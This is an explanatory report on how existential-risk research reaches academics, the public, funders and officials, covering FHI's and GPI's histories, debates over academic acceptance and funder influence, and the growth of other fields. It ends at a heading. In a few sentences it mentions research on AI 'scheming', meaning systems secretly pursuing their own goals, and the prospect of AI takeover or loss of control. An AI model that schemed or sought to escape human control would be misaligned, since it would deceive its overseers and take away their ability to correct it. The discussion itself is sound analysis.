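# How existential-risk research reaches opinion and policy: academic acceptance, answers to objections, and the measurement of impact

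## The field and its routes to decision-makers

Existential-risk research is the study of events that could kill every human or permanently ruin humanity's prospects, and of ways to prevent them. Its usual subjects are nuclear war, pandemics, climate change, asteroid strikes, very large volcanic eruptions and advanced artificial intelligence. Most people who do this work want someone to act on it, but they disagree about whom to persuade first. Some seek the approval of established academic disciplines, some write for the public, and others go straight to officials.

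### What counts as existential or catastrophic

An existential risk is a risk of human extinction or of permanent, drastic loss of humanity's future potential. The philosopher Nick Bostrom introduced the term in 2002. The second half of the definition covers disasters with survivors, such as a collapse from which nobody ever rebuilds. *The state of global catastrophic risk research* (Jehn, Engler and colleagues, 2025) gives another example, a long-lasting global dictatorship. A global catastrophic risk is a risk of serious harm on a worldwide scale, whether or not humanity could recover. Every existential risk is also a global catastrophic risk, but not the other way round.

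Researchers have not agreed on how much harm counts as "serious". Bostrom and Milan Ćirković suggested ten million deaths or ten trillion dollars of losses. In 2016 the Global Challenges Foundation proposed the death of 10 per cent of the world's population, and in 2022 Luke Kemp and colleagues proposed 25 per cent, together with severe disruption of critical systems such as food. Sundaram and Mani (2025), in *Existential Risk and Global Catastrophic Risk*, reviewed these definitions for the United Nations disaster-risk office and called both the ten-million and the 10 per cent figures arbitrary. The choice still makes a large difference to which past disasters qualify. The Black Death probably meets the 10 per cent threshold, but the influenza of 1918 does not. On the highest estimate, the influenza killed 100 million people, which is ten times the ten-million threshold but only about 5.4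 per cent of humanity.

In the Global Catastrophic Risk Management Act of 2022, now part of Title 6 (Domestic Security) of the U.S. Code, Congress defined existential risk as the potential for human extinction only. A philosopher who follows Bostrom would therefore call a permanent collapse with survivors existential, while an official who follows the statute would not.

### Who does the research and where it appears

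The best-known university centres have been the Future of Humanity Institute at Oxford, now closed, and the Centre for the Study of Existential Risk (CSER) at Cambridge. The field also includes independent bodies such as the Global Catastrophic Risk Institute and the Future of Life Institute, and think tanks such as Riesgos Catastróficos Globales, which works from a Latin American perspective. AI developers employ researchers to study the dangers of their own products. Many people also write on the subject without an institutional affiliation.

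The field's forerunners were physicists alarmed by the atomic bomb, who wrote mainly to warn the public and politicians. In the 2000s, Bostrom and the philosophers around him developed the field's vocabulary. More recently, researchers have drawn on many disciplines and paid more attention to how a failure in one system, such as shipping, spreads to others.

The field is small but has grown quickly. Jehn and colleagues searched OpenAlex, an open catalogue of research, and found 3,437 documents that mention "existential risk" or "global catastrophic risk". Yearly output, excluding the least relevant documents, rose from around 10 in 2010 to more than 150 in 2023. Even with those excluded, the figures are rough because they include some papers about "existential risks" to an industry. Sundaram and Mani ran a narrower search in Scopus, a commercial database, and found 455 documents for the first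 term and 131 for the second. Authors in the United States and Britain accounted for 64.8 per cent of the literature they found, and authors in Africa for 1.1 per cent.

Database searches also miss a lot of the research. Few if any journals specialise in the subject, and Sundaram and Mani observe that much of the output consists of reports, informally shared Google Documents, and posts on sites such as the Effective Altruism Forum, the discussion board of a movement that seeks to do the most good. The same work often appears in two places. When the journal *Earth System Dynamics* published the bibliometric review by Jehn and colleagues, FJehn (2025) posted a condensed version on a forum the same day, under the same main title. People who read only journals will get quite a different picture from people who read only forums, both of what the field has argued and of how much anyone has checked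 it.

### Five routes

Some researchers aim first at academic specialists, on the theory that a minister who hears an alarming claim about harvests will ask an agricultural scientist whether to believe it. Ideas from existential-risk research have already crossed into work on food. Jehn and colleagues identified a group of papers on global resilience and food security, beginning in 2015, that the field's founding texts had directly inspired. Once the argument has reached specialists, they or someone else must still take it to a ministry.

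Another route is through the public and the press. The *Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists* sets its "Doomsday Clock" every year to show how close its editors and advisers think humanity is to destruction, and newspapers report the setting. Jehn and colleagues credit two popular books with bringing the field's ideas to a wider audience: Bostrom's *Superintelligence* (2014), on advanced AI, and the philosopher Toby Ord's *The Precipice* (2020), a survey of existential risks.

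Researchers can bypass both the academic disciplines and the newspapers by convincing a donor, who can pay for a new organisation. *Pathways to Linking Science and Policy in the Field of Global Risk*, a guide for colleagues by Rios Rojas, Richards and Rhodes, reproduces CSER's statement that its researchers have advised philanthropic funders and a range of new research centres outside universities. The statement comes from a document CSER wrote to show its impact, and the summary does not name the funders or the new centres.

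Companies matter because they can change what they build or publish without waiting for a law. CSER lists OpenAI, DeepMind, Microsoft and the insurance market Lloyd's of London among the organisations it has worked with. Rios Rojas and colleagues caution that their tally counts each organisation once, however much work was involved, so being listed is evidence of little more than contact.

Finally, researchers can advise governments directly or take jobs inside them. For example, the UN Office for Disaster Risk Reduction and the International Science Council commissioned the Sundaram and Mani review to inform a briefing note on extreme hazards. CSER staff have also advised the Cabinet Office, the department at the centre of the British government. Their tips for colleagues are simple, such as following a script and not improvising. Researchers who become officials don't need to be invited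 to advise, and can bring the ideas to meetings that outsiders don't attend.

These routes overlap. CSER researchers who answered a House of Lords call for evidence on AI recommend following up with workshops and media articles, so a single piece of work may reach parliamentarians, specialists and newspaper readers within a few months. *The x-risk policy pipeline & interventions for improving it*, a forum post, sketches the path from research to implementation in a diagram drawn in half an hour, and warns that the real process is less simple and less one-way than the diagram suggests. Scholars who study how governments use research would agree.

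### Three uses of research

Carol Weiss, an American scholar of public policy, spent much of her career studying how officials use social science. She thought that a study rarely supplies the missing fact for a pending decision. It took, in her phrase, "an extraordinary concatenation of circumstances" for research to influence a decision directly. According to Carrie Conaway, who recommends Weiss's 1977 article to people working in education, its central claim is that officials turn to research less for solutions than to orient themselves to a problem.

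Weiss's later classification, set out in the National Research Council's *Using Science as Evidence in Public Policy* (2012), had more categories, and other scholars added to it, but three terms are enough for most purposes. *Instrumental* use means applying research to a particular decision. *Conceptual* use means that research changes how people understand a problem, whether or not they are considering a decision. *Symbolic* use means citing research to justify a decision already made.

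Suppose a university centre publishes a report estimating that a huge volcanic eruption would cut a country's grain supply by a third for two years, and that the national reserve would last three months. The agriculture ministry is setting the size of the reserve that spring, and its officials make instrumental use of the report when they double the reserve because of the estimate. A treasury official reads the same report and forgets the title. Two years later, while reviewing contracts for imported fuel, she makes conceptual use of it by asking what would happen if every supplier failed at once, a question nobody in her office used to ask. A minister makes symbolic use of it when he cites the report in a speech about new silos, which he had promised before it existed and would have built anyway.

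Someone might try to measure the report's influence by searching official records for its title. The search would find the minister's speech, where the report changed nothing, and, if the ministry kept good notes, the reserve decision. It would miss the treasury official's use of the report, which may be the kind Weiss thought most common.

The National Research Council concludes that the boundaries between these uses blur in practice, and that users themselves probably cannot say precisely how a piece of research affected them. It also sees some value in officials citing evidence only to support what they already believe, because once a politician argues from evidence, opponents find it harder to ignore that evidence or leave it unchallenged. Weiss did not assume that conceptual influence was good, since ideas may be oversimplified or wrong by the time they reach government. She suggested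 that "endarkenment" might sometimes be the better word.

### Four outcomes

Claims about the success of existential-risk research tend to conflate four outcomes: people pay attention to a risk, they come to agree with researchers' conclusions about it, a government or company adopts a policy, and the risk itself falls. The purpose of the research is to reduce the risk, and each of the other three outcomes can happen without that reduction.

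An argument can attract attention without winning agreement, and the attention can even provoke disagreement. *Working together to face humanity's greatest threats*, by Currie and Ó hÉigeartaigh, introduces a collection of papers on catastrophic risk. One comes from scholars attached to the Human Brain Project, a large European neuroscience programme. In 2018 these scholars called the growing discussion of machines that overtake human intelligence "somewhat premature" and complained that it drew attention away from more pressing problems with the specialised AI already in use.

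Agreement alone does not produce policy. An official may accept a whole report but lack the budget or legal power to act on it, or have a more urgent crisis to handle. The best numbers on how much research drops out on the way to policy come from ordinary social science. In *Climbing the Ladder of Research Utilization*, Landry, Amara and Lamari (2001) asked Canadian academics how far their recent research had moved up a six-rung ladder of use, and received 1,229 usable replies.

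| Rung | What the researcher reported | Researchers who reached it |
|---|---|---|
| Transmission | Sent results to practitioners | 868 |
| Cognition | Practitioners read and understood them | 800 |
| Reference | Practitioners cited the work in reports or plans | 630 |
| Effort | Practitioners tried to adopt the results | 534 |
| Influence | Results influenced a decision | 460 |
| Application | Results led to an application | 412 |

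About a third of the academics reached the top, more than Weiss's account might suggest. But the academics graded themselves, and an answer of "sometimes" was enough to count. The figure also counts researchers rather than studies, so it could include someone with one success in a dozen studies. The pattern of causes seems more robust. Users' receptiveness predicted progress up the first five rungs, whereas a deliberate focus on users' needs predicted progress up none. Landry and colleagues also found that researchers' dissemination efforts helped get results out and cited, but did little for the rungs that involve decisions. If the same holds for existential-risk research, a well-publicised report may stall for reasons unrelated to its quality or publicity.

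The ladder stops at application, so it cannot show whether the application did any good. For example, the 2022 Act required the Secretary of Homeland Security to submit a report on global catastrophic risk within a year and then every ten years. Willis, Narayanan and colleagues (2024), at the research organisation RAND, produced an assessment in response. This is an adopted policy and may lead to better preparation, but a completed assessment does not by itself make a pandemic less likely. The International Health Regulations require much more, since they bind governments to prepare for outbreaks and report them. They were in force when Covid-19 arrived, but the preparation was missing. Sundaram and Mani cite a 2021 analysis which found that many countries had applied the regulations only in part, did not know them well enough, or deliberately ignored them.

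Universities use the word "impact" for two different things. *Academic impact* is influence on other scholars, which universities usually measure in citations. *Policy impact*, as Rios Rojas and colleagues use the term, covers much more than policy. They adopt the official British definition, which includes any effect, change or benefit beyond academia, whether to the economy, culture, public policy or quality of life. Their examples of indicators include gaining new skills, getting a topic onto a technology company's agenda, and creating a bill in Parliament. A researcher could therefore truthfully claim policy impact when nobody has adopted a policy. *Policy uptake* is narrower and easier to check, because it means the appearance of a finding or proposal in an official document, budget, institution or law.

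### Why the evidence is unusually hard to get

Road-safety researchers can count deaths before and after a new speed limit, but nobody can make the same comparison for human extinction. Sundaram and Mani, discussing responsibility for such disasters, point out that there are no data to draw on because the disasters have not happened yet. Currie and Ó hÉigeartaigh add that people have little chance to learn from the past when events are very rare or unprecedented.

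Waiting does not help much either. Take a catastrophe with a one-in-a-thousand chance of happening each year, and suppose a treaty halves that chance. Without the treaty, the probability of getting through twenty years unharmed is about 98 per cent. With it, the probability is about 99 per cent. Twenty quiet years are almost exactly what one would expect either way, so they say next to nothing about whether the treaty worked. (These figures are for illustration, and they flatter the real situation, in which nobody knows the starting risk.)

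Estimates of the starting risk vary widely. Ord puts the chance of existential catastrophe this century at about one in six, though he admits significant uncertainties, and the chance of one caused by volcanoes at one in 10,000. Michael Cassidy and Lara Mani, writing in 2022, put the chance of a civilisation-threatening eruption this century as high as one in six. The volcano estimates differ partly because they measure different things, since an eruption could threaten civilisation without destroying humanity's long-term potential. Even so, a funder would draw opposite conclusions from the two numbers about whether volcanoes deserve money.

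Researchers rely on indirect evidence. They study smaller disasters such as Covid-19 and extrapolate to larger ones, or they measure something a policy changes directly, such as the tonnes of grain in a reserve, and argue that more of it would save lives in a catastrophe. Both approaches are sensible, but they depend on a theory of how an unobserved catastrophe would unfold. Sometimes researchers cannot tell from the theory even whether a policy would raise or lower the risk. John Halstead, in one of the papers that Currie and Ó hÉigeartaigh introduce, asks this about research on geoengineering, the deliberate alteration of the climate to offset warming. He finds a plausible case that it would increase existential risk, a plausible case that it would reduce it, and no clear method of weighing them. A government that funded such research on the field's advice, hoping to reduce existential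 risk, might therefore increase it.

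## Arguments over seeking academic acceptance

Researchers who disagree about whether to seek academic acceptance often have different academics in mind. Some mean specialists in the subject, such as climate modellers for nuclear winter or machine-learning researchers for AI. Others mean academia in general, including the hiring panels, grant committees and faculty boards that decide whether a topic belongs in a university, usually without being expert in it. Others would settle for a few eminent people whose support makes a topic respectable. A topic can have one kind of acceptance without the others. By 2016 AI safety had an institute at Oxford and a new centre at Berkeley, founded by the computer scientist Stuart Russell. Yet David Krueger, an AI professor at the University of Montreal, says in Transformer's *The perils of AI safety's insularity* that until quite recently most academics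 dismissed the field as "very fringe".

### What acceptance would provide

Supporters of seeking academic acceptance argue that peers find mistakes. Finding them matters more in existential-risk research than in most fields because the probabilities are so small. Suppose physicists calculate that a particle accelerator has a one-in-a-billion chance of destroying the Earth, and that one such calculation in a thousand contains a serious error. The chance of an error is then a million times larger than the risk they reported, so checking their work matters far more than refining their figure. In *Future of Humanity Institute 2005-2024*, the final report of Oxford's FHI, Sandberg (2024) describes how he, Toby Ord and Rafaela Hillerbrand applied this reasoning to accelerator disasters and found earlier risk analysis "somewhat flawed".

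The AI safety community may be short of critics of this kind. Its members often work, live and socialise together, and much of their research appears on their own forums. Transformer, an online publication about AI, quotes researchers who compare studies of "scheming" (AI systems secretly pursuing their own goals) with the ape-language research of fifty years ago, in which scientists were too quick to see the results they hoped for. Specialists in language processing also complain that newcomers to mechanistic interpretability, the study of what goes on inside a model, keep rediscovering existing methods.

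Journals don't reliably supply the missing criticism. Transformer also reports that overworked computer scientists hand papers to ChatGPT to review, so often that a leading conference has condemned the practice. Reviewers can also pass an idea that other specialists go on to dispute for years. In 2010 Bostrom, Milan Ćirković and Sandberg published a paper on the "anthropic shadow", the idea that catastrophes that wipe out observers' ancestors may look rarer in the historical record than they are, because nobody is alive to record them. Fourteen years later the philosopher Teruji Thomas challenged the idea in *Dispelling the Anthropic Shadow*, a working paper that appears in the Global Priorities Institute's *History of GPI*. Much of the useful checking happens after publication, and it needs specialists who care enough to read the work closely. That is a reason to want acceptance by the technical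 field, since a famous supporter does not help much with finding errors.

Disciplines also train people. *The role of academia in AI Safety*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, argues that a hard technical problem needs experts rather than volunteers, and that universities are better at mentoring them. A commenter agreed that the field should try to win over talented academics, but doubted that a given person would get more done as a graduate student than as an employee of a non-profit. He pointed out that researchers at AI companies had made much of the progress in mechanistic interpretability. The post's author replied that two of the best-known methods in interpretability more broadly, SHAP and LIME, came from universities. They eventually agreed that where to do each project should be decided case by case.

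This argument has weakened in AI, because the field now trains many of its own recruits. Applications to MATS, a mentoring programme for new safety researchers, have risen about twentyfold in three years. But an organisation that needs a volcanologist still has to find one trained at a university, and that training may be too narrow. FHI often found its applicants uninterested in linking their research to anyone else's, and in 2018 it started a two-year programme to broaden promising young researchers.

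The last part of the case for academic acceptance is that officials cannot check a climate model themselves and may instead ask whether a university employs the person presenting it. The forum author describes academia as the way the world tells "knowledge from quackery". Transformer cites a Pew survey in which the vast majority of American adults were confident that scientists would act in the public's interest, and concludes that AI safety researchers gave up some of this trust when they abandoned academia's procedures. The survey is limited support for that conclusion because it measured the public's confidence in scientists, not officials' confidence in peer review. If officials do use academic standing as a shortcut, a university's name or an eminent signatory would be enough, and specialists' opinions would matter only to officials who asked for them.

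### What it might cost

The most common complaint is that academia is too slow. Marius Hobbhahn, who runs the AI safety non-profit Apollo Research, says that even the fastest conferences take about three months to publish a paper, which he likens to three years in other fields. A commenter on the forum post thought academia might take a hundred years to solve the problem of controlling advanced AI, when the world needs a solution in ten. A delay of a few months hardly matters for research on asteroids or volcanoes, but in AI it is a good reason to warn people before a journal publishes the paper. It doesn't justify never submitting the paper, since machine-learning researchers routinely post their work online first and send it to reviewers later.

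Lack of time may not be the main obstacle. In 2023 Krueger listed the reasons AI safety researchers outside universities gave him for not publishing in the usual venues. They said they already worked with everyone they wanted to talk to, they didn't know how to write machine-learning papers, and they were too busy and nobody wanted to do it.

A more serious objection is that universities reward safe questions. The philosopher Adrian Currie argued in 2018 that research on existential risk needs creativity, which the ordinary incentives of science discourage. For example, a crop scientist with two years left on her contract could apply an established model to one more country, which will almost certainly give her a paper. Or she could ask how people would eat if the sun dimmed for a decade, which may give her nothing to show the next hiring panel. She has reason to avoid the second question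 even if none of her colleagues disapprove of it. Currie concluded that science should change its incentives, not that researchers should leave.

Critics of academic AI research similarly expect academics to study today's systems, and whichever small problems yield quick papers, while neglecting the hardest parts of the subject. The forum author answered that a demand for well-defined problems would help the field, because at the time it could barely measure its progress. Both could be right at different stages, since the demand helps once someone has found a problem worth defining but can push people towards the wrong one before then.

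Universities may also bend a topic to fit what they already do. One commenter suspected that if a donor endowed a professorship in AI safety, the university would spend the money on whatever its professors were already doing and add "AGI safety" (AGI stands for artificial general intelligence) to its press releases. He preferred to fund a specific project under a named academic. His objection therefore applies to buying a place in academia in general, and does not rule out working with specialists who want to do the research.

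### The Future of Humanity Institute

FHI worked within a university for nineteen years. Bostrom founded it in 2005 in Oxford's Faculty of Philosophy, with three years of funding from the entrepreneur James Martin. According to Sandberg, one of its earliest researchers, academic funders like prestige, a track record, a clear target and an obvious disciplinary home, and FHI started with none of these.

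In the early years FHI had three salaried researchers besides Bostrom. They felt they had to write papers that were "academically legible", and they sometimes studied less relevant topics to bring in funding. Academics from outside the institute sat on its appointment panels, which restricted whom it could hire. Its first major project, funded by the European Union, was on the ethics of human enhancement. The worry that seeking academic acceptance distorts the choice of topics is therefore partly justified here, though Bostrom was interested in enhancement anyway. Despite the pressure, FHI produced 40 journal papers and 43 other articles and chapters in under two years, some of which later researchers cited widely.

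The pressure eased when philanthropists took over the funding. Open Philanthropy gave £1.6 million in 2017 and £13.3 million in 2018, and the money behind the second grant was then the largest donation in the faculty's history. *Looking Back at the Future of Humanity Institute*, Ough's history for the magazine Asterisk, describes how the institute and the faculty came to value different things. Niel Bowerman, a former assistant director, told Ough that the faculty valued well-cited papers in prestigious journals, while FHI valued "cool ideas that could improve the world". FHI grew to about 40 staff and became larger than the faculty that housed it.

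In 2020 the faculty stopped the Future of Humanity Institute (FHI) from hiring and fundraising. In late 2023 it decided not to renew the remaining contracts, and FHI closed on 16 April 2024. In its closing statement, FHI blamed "administrative headwinds". Staff jokingly measured effort in "Oxfords". One Oxford was the work of reading and writing 308 emails, the number it once took them to get access to a small grant that the university had already approved. During the pandemic they had to forgo money for expanding a Covid forecasting project because the grant would have been too hard for the university to administer.

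Others put more of the blame on FHI. Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh, who used to work there, wrote that it "constantly incurred heavy costs for being uncooperative". Owen Cotton-Barratt, in his 2021 resignation letter, faulted Bostrom for putting his own research ahead of relations with the university. Sandberg concedes much of this. He writes that FHI did not invest enough in "university politics and sociality" and made serious missteps because it misjudged how other parts of the university would receive its messages.

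The faculty's account is largely missing. Daily Nous, a news site for philosophers, noted after the closure that the reasons for the freeze were not public. Bostrom says the university told him it lacked the capacity to manage the institute. The university had suspended him in 2023 over a racist statement in an email he wrote in 1996, for which he apologised. Its investigators concluded that he did not hold racist views, and he says the university said the affair had nothing to do with the closure. Ough's history relies on FHI's staff, because the faculty's chair declined an interview and the university sent only a general statement. Asterisk, which published the history, also receives money from Open Philanthropy.

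FHI was better accepted by AI researchers than by its own faculty. Its members began attending and publishing at AI conferences, partly because AI practitioners doubted that AI safety involved any real science, and Sandberg thinks this helped to make the subject credible. But acceptance by machine-learning researchers did not protect the institute from a board of philosophers. FHI's AI governance team left the university in 2021 to escape the faculty's restrictions and has survived as an independent centre.

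### The Global Priorities Institute

The Global Priorities Institute (GPI) tried more deliberately to be a normal academic institute. It opened at Oxford in 2018, in the same faculty, to study how people can do the most good and to persuade other academics to take up the question. GPI gave priority to projects that "the normal run of academic research" was unlikely to produce, then wrote up the results for ordinary philosophy and economics journals. Ough calls it "less zany than FHI and more academically legible".

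By academic standards the strategy worked, at least in philosophy. GPI's staff published in *Ethics*, *Noûs* and *The Journal of Philosophy*, which are among the discipline's leading journals. In economics, GPI's research affiliates, rather than its staff, wrote the papers on its list from *Econometrica* and the *American Economic Review*, so the institute may have attracted economists who were already sympathetic more than it persuaded others. GPI also held 20 academic workshops, and its training programme for future doctoral students placed 14 people at universities such as Stanford, MIT and Chicago. In *Current plans as the incoming director of the Global Priorities Institute*, Vivalt credits the founding director, Hilary Greaves, with building a community of philosophers and economists around the subject.

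GPI closed at the end of July 2025, and the history it published on closing gives no reason. Ough had pointed to its survival as evidence that the faculty could accept an institute of this kind. GPI lasted seven years and FHI nineteen, so academic respectability evidently did not guarantee a long life. Nor had it made GPI independent of the field's usual donors. Open Philanthropy recommended two grants totalling £2,395,000 for its operating costs, on top of earlier support in February 2023. None of this shows that money caused the closure or that the strategy failed, because GPI wanted academics to take up its questions, and they can keep doing that without it. The 14 graduates and the people who wrote those papers are better placed than any institute to keep the subject going.

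### "Democratising Risk" and the influence of funders

An institute that uses a donor's money to escape academic pressure may come under pressure from the donor instead. Two researchers in the field, Carla Zoe Cremer, then at FHI, and Luke Kemp, at CSER in Cambridge, made this complaint publicly. In *Democratising Risk*, Cremer and Kemp (2021) argued that the study of existential risk is dominated by one outlook, which they named the "techno-utopian approach". They describe it as combining three beliefs. Transhumanism is the belief that exploring ways of living beyond the human has value. Under total utilitarianism, people should maximise total wellbeing in the universe, whoever enjoys it. Under strong longtermism, people should sometimes choose whatever has the best expected effect on the very long-run future, even at the expense of people alive today.

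Cremer and Kemp object that these beliefs are built into the field's definitions. On Bostrom's definition, humanity suffers an existential catastrophe if it never reaches technological maturity. A billion years of fair and sustainable life without major technological progress would therefore belong in the same category as extinction in a nuclear war. They think few people would accept this. Their evidence is thin, as they partly admit. In a survey they cite, 23.6 per cent of philosophers favoured consequentialism, the broad family to which utilitarianism belongs, but nobody had asked the wider public about the full set of beliefs. They also accept that an unpopular view may be correct, but argue that relying on one such view is dangerous when so much is uncertain.

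Cremer and Kemp also criticise the field's methods. In the book-chapter version of *Democratising Risk*, Cremer and Kemp (2024) say that researchers use simple models that take one threat at a time, and that they lag behind the practice of climate scientists and specialists in disaster risk. They want the field to separate the study of how a catastrophe might happen from the ethics of extinction. They also want it to borrow better methods, recruit more widely, and put its policy proposals to some form of democratic judgement. Their criticisms support engaging with the relevant technical fields but not acquiring prestige, because they regard the concentration of researchers at Oxford, Cambridge and the San Francisco Bay Area as part of what makes the field elitist.

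On funding, the paper mostly lists sums. By December 2021, for example, Open Philanthropy had given $196 million to work on risks from AI, though not all of it concerned existential risk. Such figures are evidence that researchers depend on a few donors, but not that donors influence what researchers write. Cremer (2021) gave evidence of that influence in a forum post, *Democratising Risk—or how EA deals with critics*. She wrote that the published text was version 28, that more than 20 people had reviewed it, and that some had tried to prevent its publication, largely for fear of offending funders. Senior scholars had privately told her and her co-author, Kemp, that any criticism of effective altruism's central figures could cost them the movement's funding. Cremer added that she and Kemp did not know whether the fear was justified.

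Several funders replied that it wasn't. One wrote that he would not hold the criticism against the authors or their institutions in any decision he made. Another wrote that whoever had warned them did not speak for Open Philanthropy, and others offered to pay for more critical work. A less friendly commenter blamed the paper itself, which he found poorly argued and too broad, with citations where it needed arguments. He also noticed that it never discussed how democratic decisions could include future generations. He thought researchers who keep making bad arguments should eventually lose their funding, but conceded that people inside a paradigm have trouble telling whether a criticism is bad or just challenges the paradigm.

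The funders' assurances do not fully answer Cremer, because researchers who expect a penalty will censor themselves even if none exists. Her account, however, covers only one paper. Transformer's article on insularity is a small piece of evidence for the funders' side, because it criticises the field that Open Philanthropy helped to build, and Open Philanthropy, now called Coefficient Giving, is the main funder of Transformer's publisher. Finding out whether critics are penalised would require comparing their later grants with those of similar researchers who kept quiet.

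### Going straight to officials

Researchers who want to change policy could try to bypass academics altogether. *The current bottleneck is political will, not research* (2026), a forum post by the head of CeSIA, an AI safety think tank, makes a strong version of this case. The author argues that companies and governments already know of useful measures that they aren't applying, such as screening orders for synthetic DNA, which could stop someone from buying the ingredients of a dangerous virus. The author guesses that most of the world's 100 to 1,000 most influential policymakers have never had a serious conversation about catastrophic risk from AI. American AI governance has about 3.6 researchers for every advocate, and the author would prefer equal numbers, or even three advocates for each researcher.

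This dispute differs slightly from the one about academic acceptance, since a think tank can do research without seeking universities' approval. But both are about how a small field should use its people. The post cites a count by the campaign group Corporate Europe Observatory that casts some doubt on the idea that officials defer to professors. Of 97 senior European Commission meetings on AI in 2023, 84 were with industry, 12 with civil society and one with academics. The count doesn't show whom the officials believed, or how many academics had asked for a meeting.

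Commenters challenged the post on two main points. One doubted that existing best practices were good enough to deserve so much advocacy. The author agreed that they might not be enough for superintelligence, but replied that measures such as incident reporting would also produce the data to show whether they worked. Another commenter questioned the evidence that hardly anyone raises the gravest risks. The author had searched 1,534 submissions to a United Nations consultation on AI and found the word "takeover" in just one. The commenter had an AI model read them all, and it found that 108, or 7 per cent, raised loss of control or something close to it. After rereading 64 of them with another model, the author maintained that only about nine, or 0.6 per cent of all submissions, explicitly discussed extinction or human disempowerment. The 7 per cent figure is the better measure of whether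 these organisations have heard of the problem, though it is still low.

The hardest objection for the author to answer comes from the policy analyst Dean Ball, who takes superintelligence fairly seriously but fears that hasty laws would lock in the wrong rules. The author responds that if the chance of an AI takeover is about even, doing nothing is far more dangerous. That answer depends entirely on the estimate, and officials have good reason to ask who else has checked it, so the author still needs the support of independent experts.

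The author also admits that open advocates meet a "glass ceiling" in international institutions, and that CeSIA gets some of its invitations because officials see it as a serious organisation. The author proposes that some groups campaign from outside while others keep their access to institutions. When Anthropic's Mythos model raised alarm about cyberattacks in 2026, ministerial staff asked the author whether it was all hype, and the author had to be "the trusted person in the room". The think tank had earned that trust without the backing of a faculty or a journal, though the author can't say whether a professor would have had an easier time.

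## What happened to other young fields

Other small groups have asked established scientists to take an unusual idea seriously, and some failed. Two studies try to work out why. Muehlhauser (2017), in *Some Case Studies in Early Field Growth*, wrote short histories of eight fields and movements for the funder Open Philanthropy. Snodin, then at the Future of Humanity Institute, worked with Megan Kinniment to score ten technology fields, year by year, on 29 factors that might help a field grow. Both studies include molecular nanotechnology as a failure, so agreement between them is weaker evidence than if they had looked at different fields.

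### Cryonics and molecular nanotechnology

Muehlhauser chose his cases mainly because they resembled research on AI risk as it stood in mid-2016, and because good histories of them existed. He studied bioethics fairly thoroughly and the other fields more quickly, and warns that his impressions of those are more likely to be wrong. Two of the eight fields, cryonics and molecular nanotechnology, grew especially slowly.

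Cryonics is the practice of storing people at very low temperatures when medicine can no longer keep them alive, in the hope that future doctors will revive them. It began in the 1960s, and by the time Muehlhauser wrote, companies had preserved only about 250 people. Molecular nanotechnology is a proposal to build tiny machines, called assemblers, that would bond atoms precisely enough to make almost anything the laws of nature allow. It is much more ambitious than the chemistry and materials science that most people now call nanotechnology.

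Advocates of both ideas went to the public before they had done much technical work. Eric Drexler, who founded molecular nanotechnology, published a popular book about it, *Engines of Creation*, in 1986. His technical book, *Nanosystems*, followed six years later, according to the Foresight Institute's *The Ultimate Manufacturing Technology*, a history by supporters of the idea. The media coverage annoyed chemists and cryobiologists (who study how cold affects living tissue), because ideas with no compelling scientific support were getting more attention than their own work. Some also suspected, wrongly, that the publicity had brought in a lot of money. The advocates made this worse by being dismissive of chemistry and cryobiology, the fields from which they most needed recruits and grants.

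Cryobiologists then tried to keep cryonicists out of their field. Sociologists call this *boundary work*, in which members of a discipline try to mark some people or claims as outside legitimate science. According to the account Muehlhauser uses, cryobiologists called cryonicists frauds until the cryonicists threatened to sue. The cryobiologists passed over colleagues with links to cryonics for promotion in their professional societies, or asked them to resign, and changed the bylaws to stop more people with such links from joining. They threatened to boycott the only supplier of suitable storage vessels, so the cryonicists had to build their own. They also urged California's funeral regulator to investigate cryonicists and shut them down.

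Muehlhauser gives less detail about the chemists. His account centres on the National Nanotechnology Initiative, a large American research programme of the early 2000s. Its organisers largely excluded Drexler and set aside his assemblers in favour of more feasible work.

Both accounts come partly from the fields' own supporters. Muehlhauser took the list of things cryobiologists did from an article by Mike Darwin, a cryonicist who he notes may be biased. For nanotechnology, he drew on conversations with some of its earliest advocates. He also writes that, even if he has the history right, it isn't clear that better manners would have helped either field much. It may be impossible to revive a frozen person or build an assembler, and that alone may explain why so few scientists joined.

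### Bioethics and law and economics

Bioethicists also annoyed people in neighbouring fields, but they succeeded. Until the 1960s, American doctors were the accepted authorities on medical ethics. Then heart transplants and scandals such as the Tuskegee syphilis experiment raised questions that most of the medical profession regarded as a distraction from treating patients. Theologians and philosophers began working on these questions full-time. When government commissions and courts needed experts in the 1970s and 1980s, they had already studied the issues, and they had a lasting influence on the early laws and rulings.

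They also took over the teaching of medical ethics. None of the 94 American medical schools that answered a 1972 survey required a course in it, but 84 per cent of medical schools did by 1984. Hardly any textbooks existed, so teachers used *Principles of Biomedical Ethics*, by two bioethicists, and generations of doctors learned to discuss ethics in its terms. Muehlhauser estimates that foundations and other early funders spent $10 million to $20 million on the field by the end of the 1970s. He thinks it would have grown much more slowly without them, though he can't be sure.

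The historian Robert Baker, whom Muehlhauser quotes at length, compares America with Europe, where hospitals had the same new machines and dilemmas but medical societies never gave up their authority over ethics. The Royal Dutch Medical Association, for example, negotiated the rules on euthanasia with the legal authorities without involving bioethicists in any major decision. On Baker's account, bioethicists became powerful in America but remained second-rank in Europe because only the American doctors had left ethical questions to others. This comparison is better evidence than most single histories provide, because the new technology was much the same in both places while the doctors' behaviour differed.

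Law and economics, the use of economic reasoning to analyse legal rules, is another success. It began at the University of Chicago in the 1940s and 1950s and owed much of its later growth to one organiser, Henry Manne. He ran courses of several weeks that taught economics to law professors, and another programme for federal judges, which 40 per cent of them had attended by 1990. He also started a scheme that paid for economics students to take law degrees, and 16 of its 33 fellows went on to academic jobs. In the 1980s the John M. Olin Foundation paid for programmes at elite law schools, and other schools then felt they had to keep up. Muehlhauser takes most of this from a history by Steven Teles, who thinks professors and judges came to the seminars because they found them intellectually exciting.

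The founders of law and economics were not tactful. Douglas Baird, later dean of the Chicago law school, recalled that Richard Posner would spend six weeks reading family law and then explain why everyone in it was "100 percent wrong". The specialists would reply that they were only 80 percent wrong. So rudeness to established scholars cannot be enough to ruin a field. Law and economics may have fared differently from nanotechnology because a law professor could check Posner's argument at his desk and a judge could use it in her next case, while a chemist who read *Engines of Creation* had nothing to try.

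The conservative foundations that paid for law and economics also liked the conclusions it tended to produce. Muehlhauser makes a similar point about neoliberalism, another of his success stories, whose policies were likely to benefit big business and wealthy individuals. He warns that the same strategy may not work for ideas without such a constituency. Existential-risk research has had rich donors, but the benefits of preventing a pandemic are spread thinly across nearly everyone.

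### Ten technology fields

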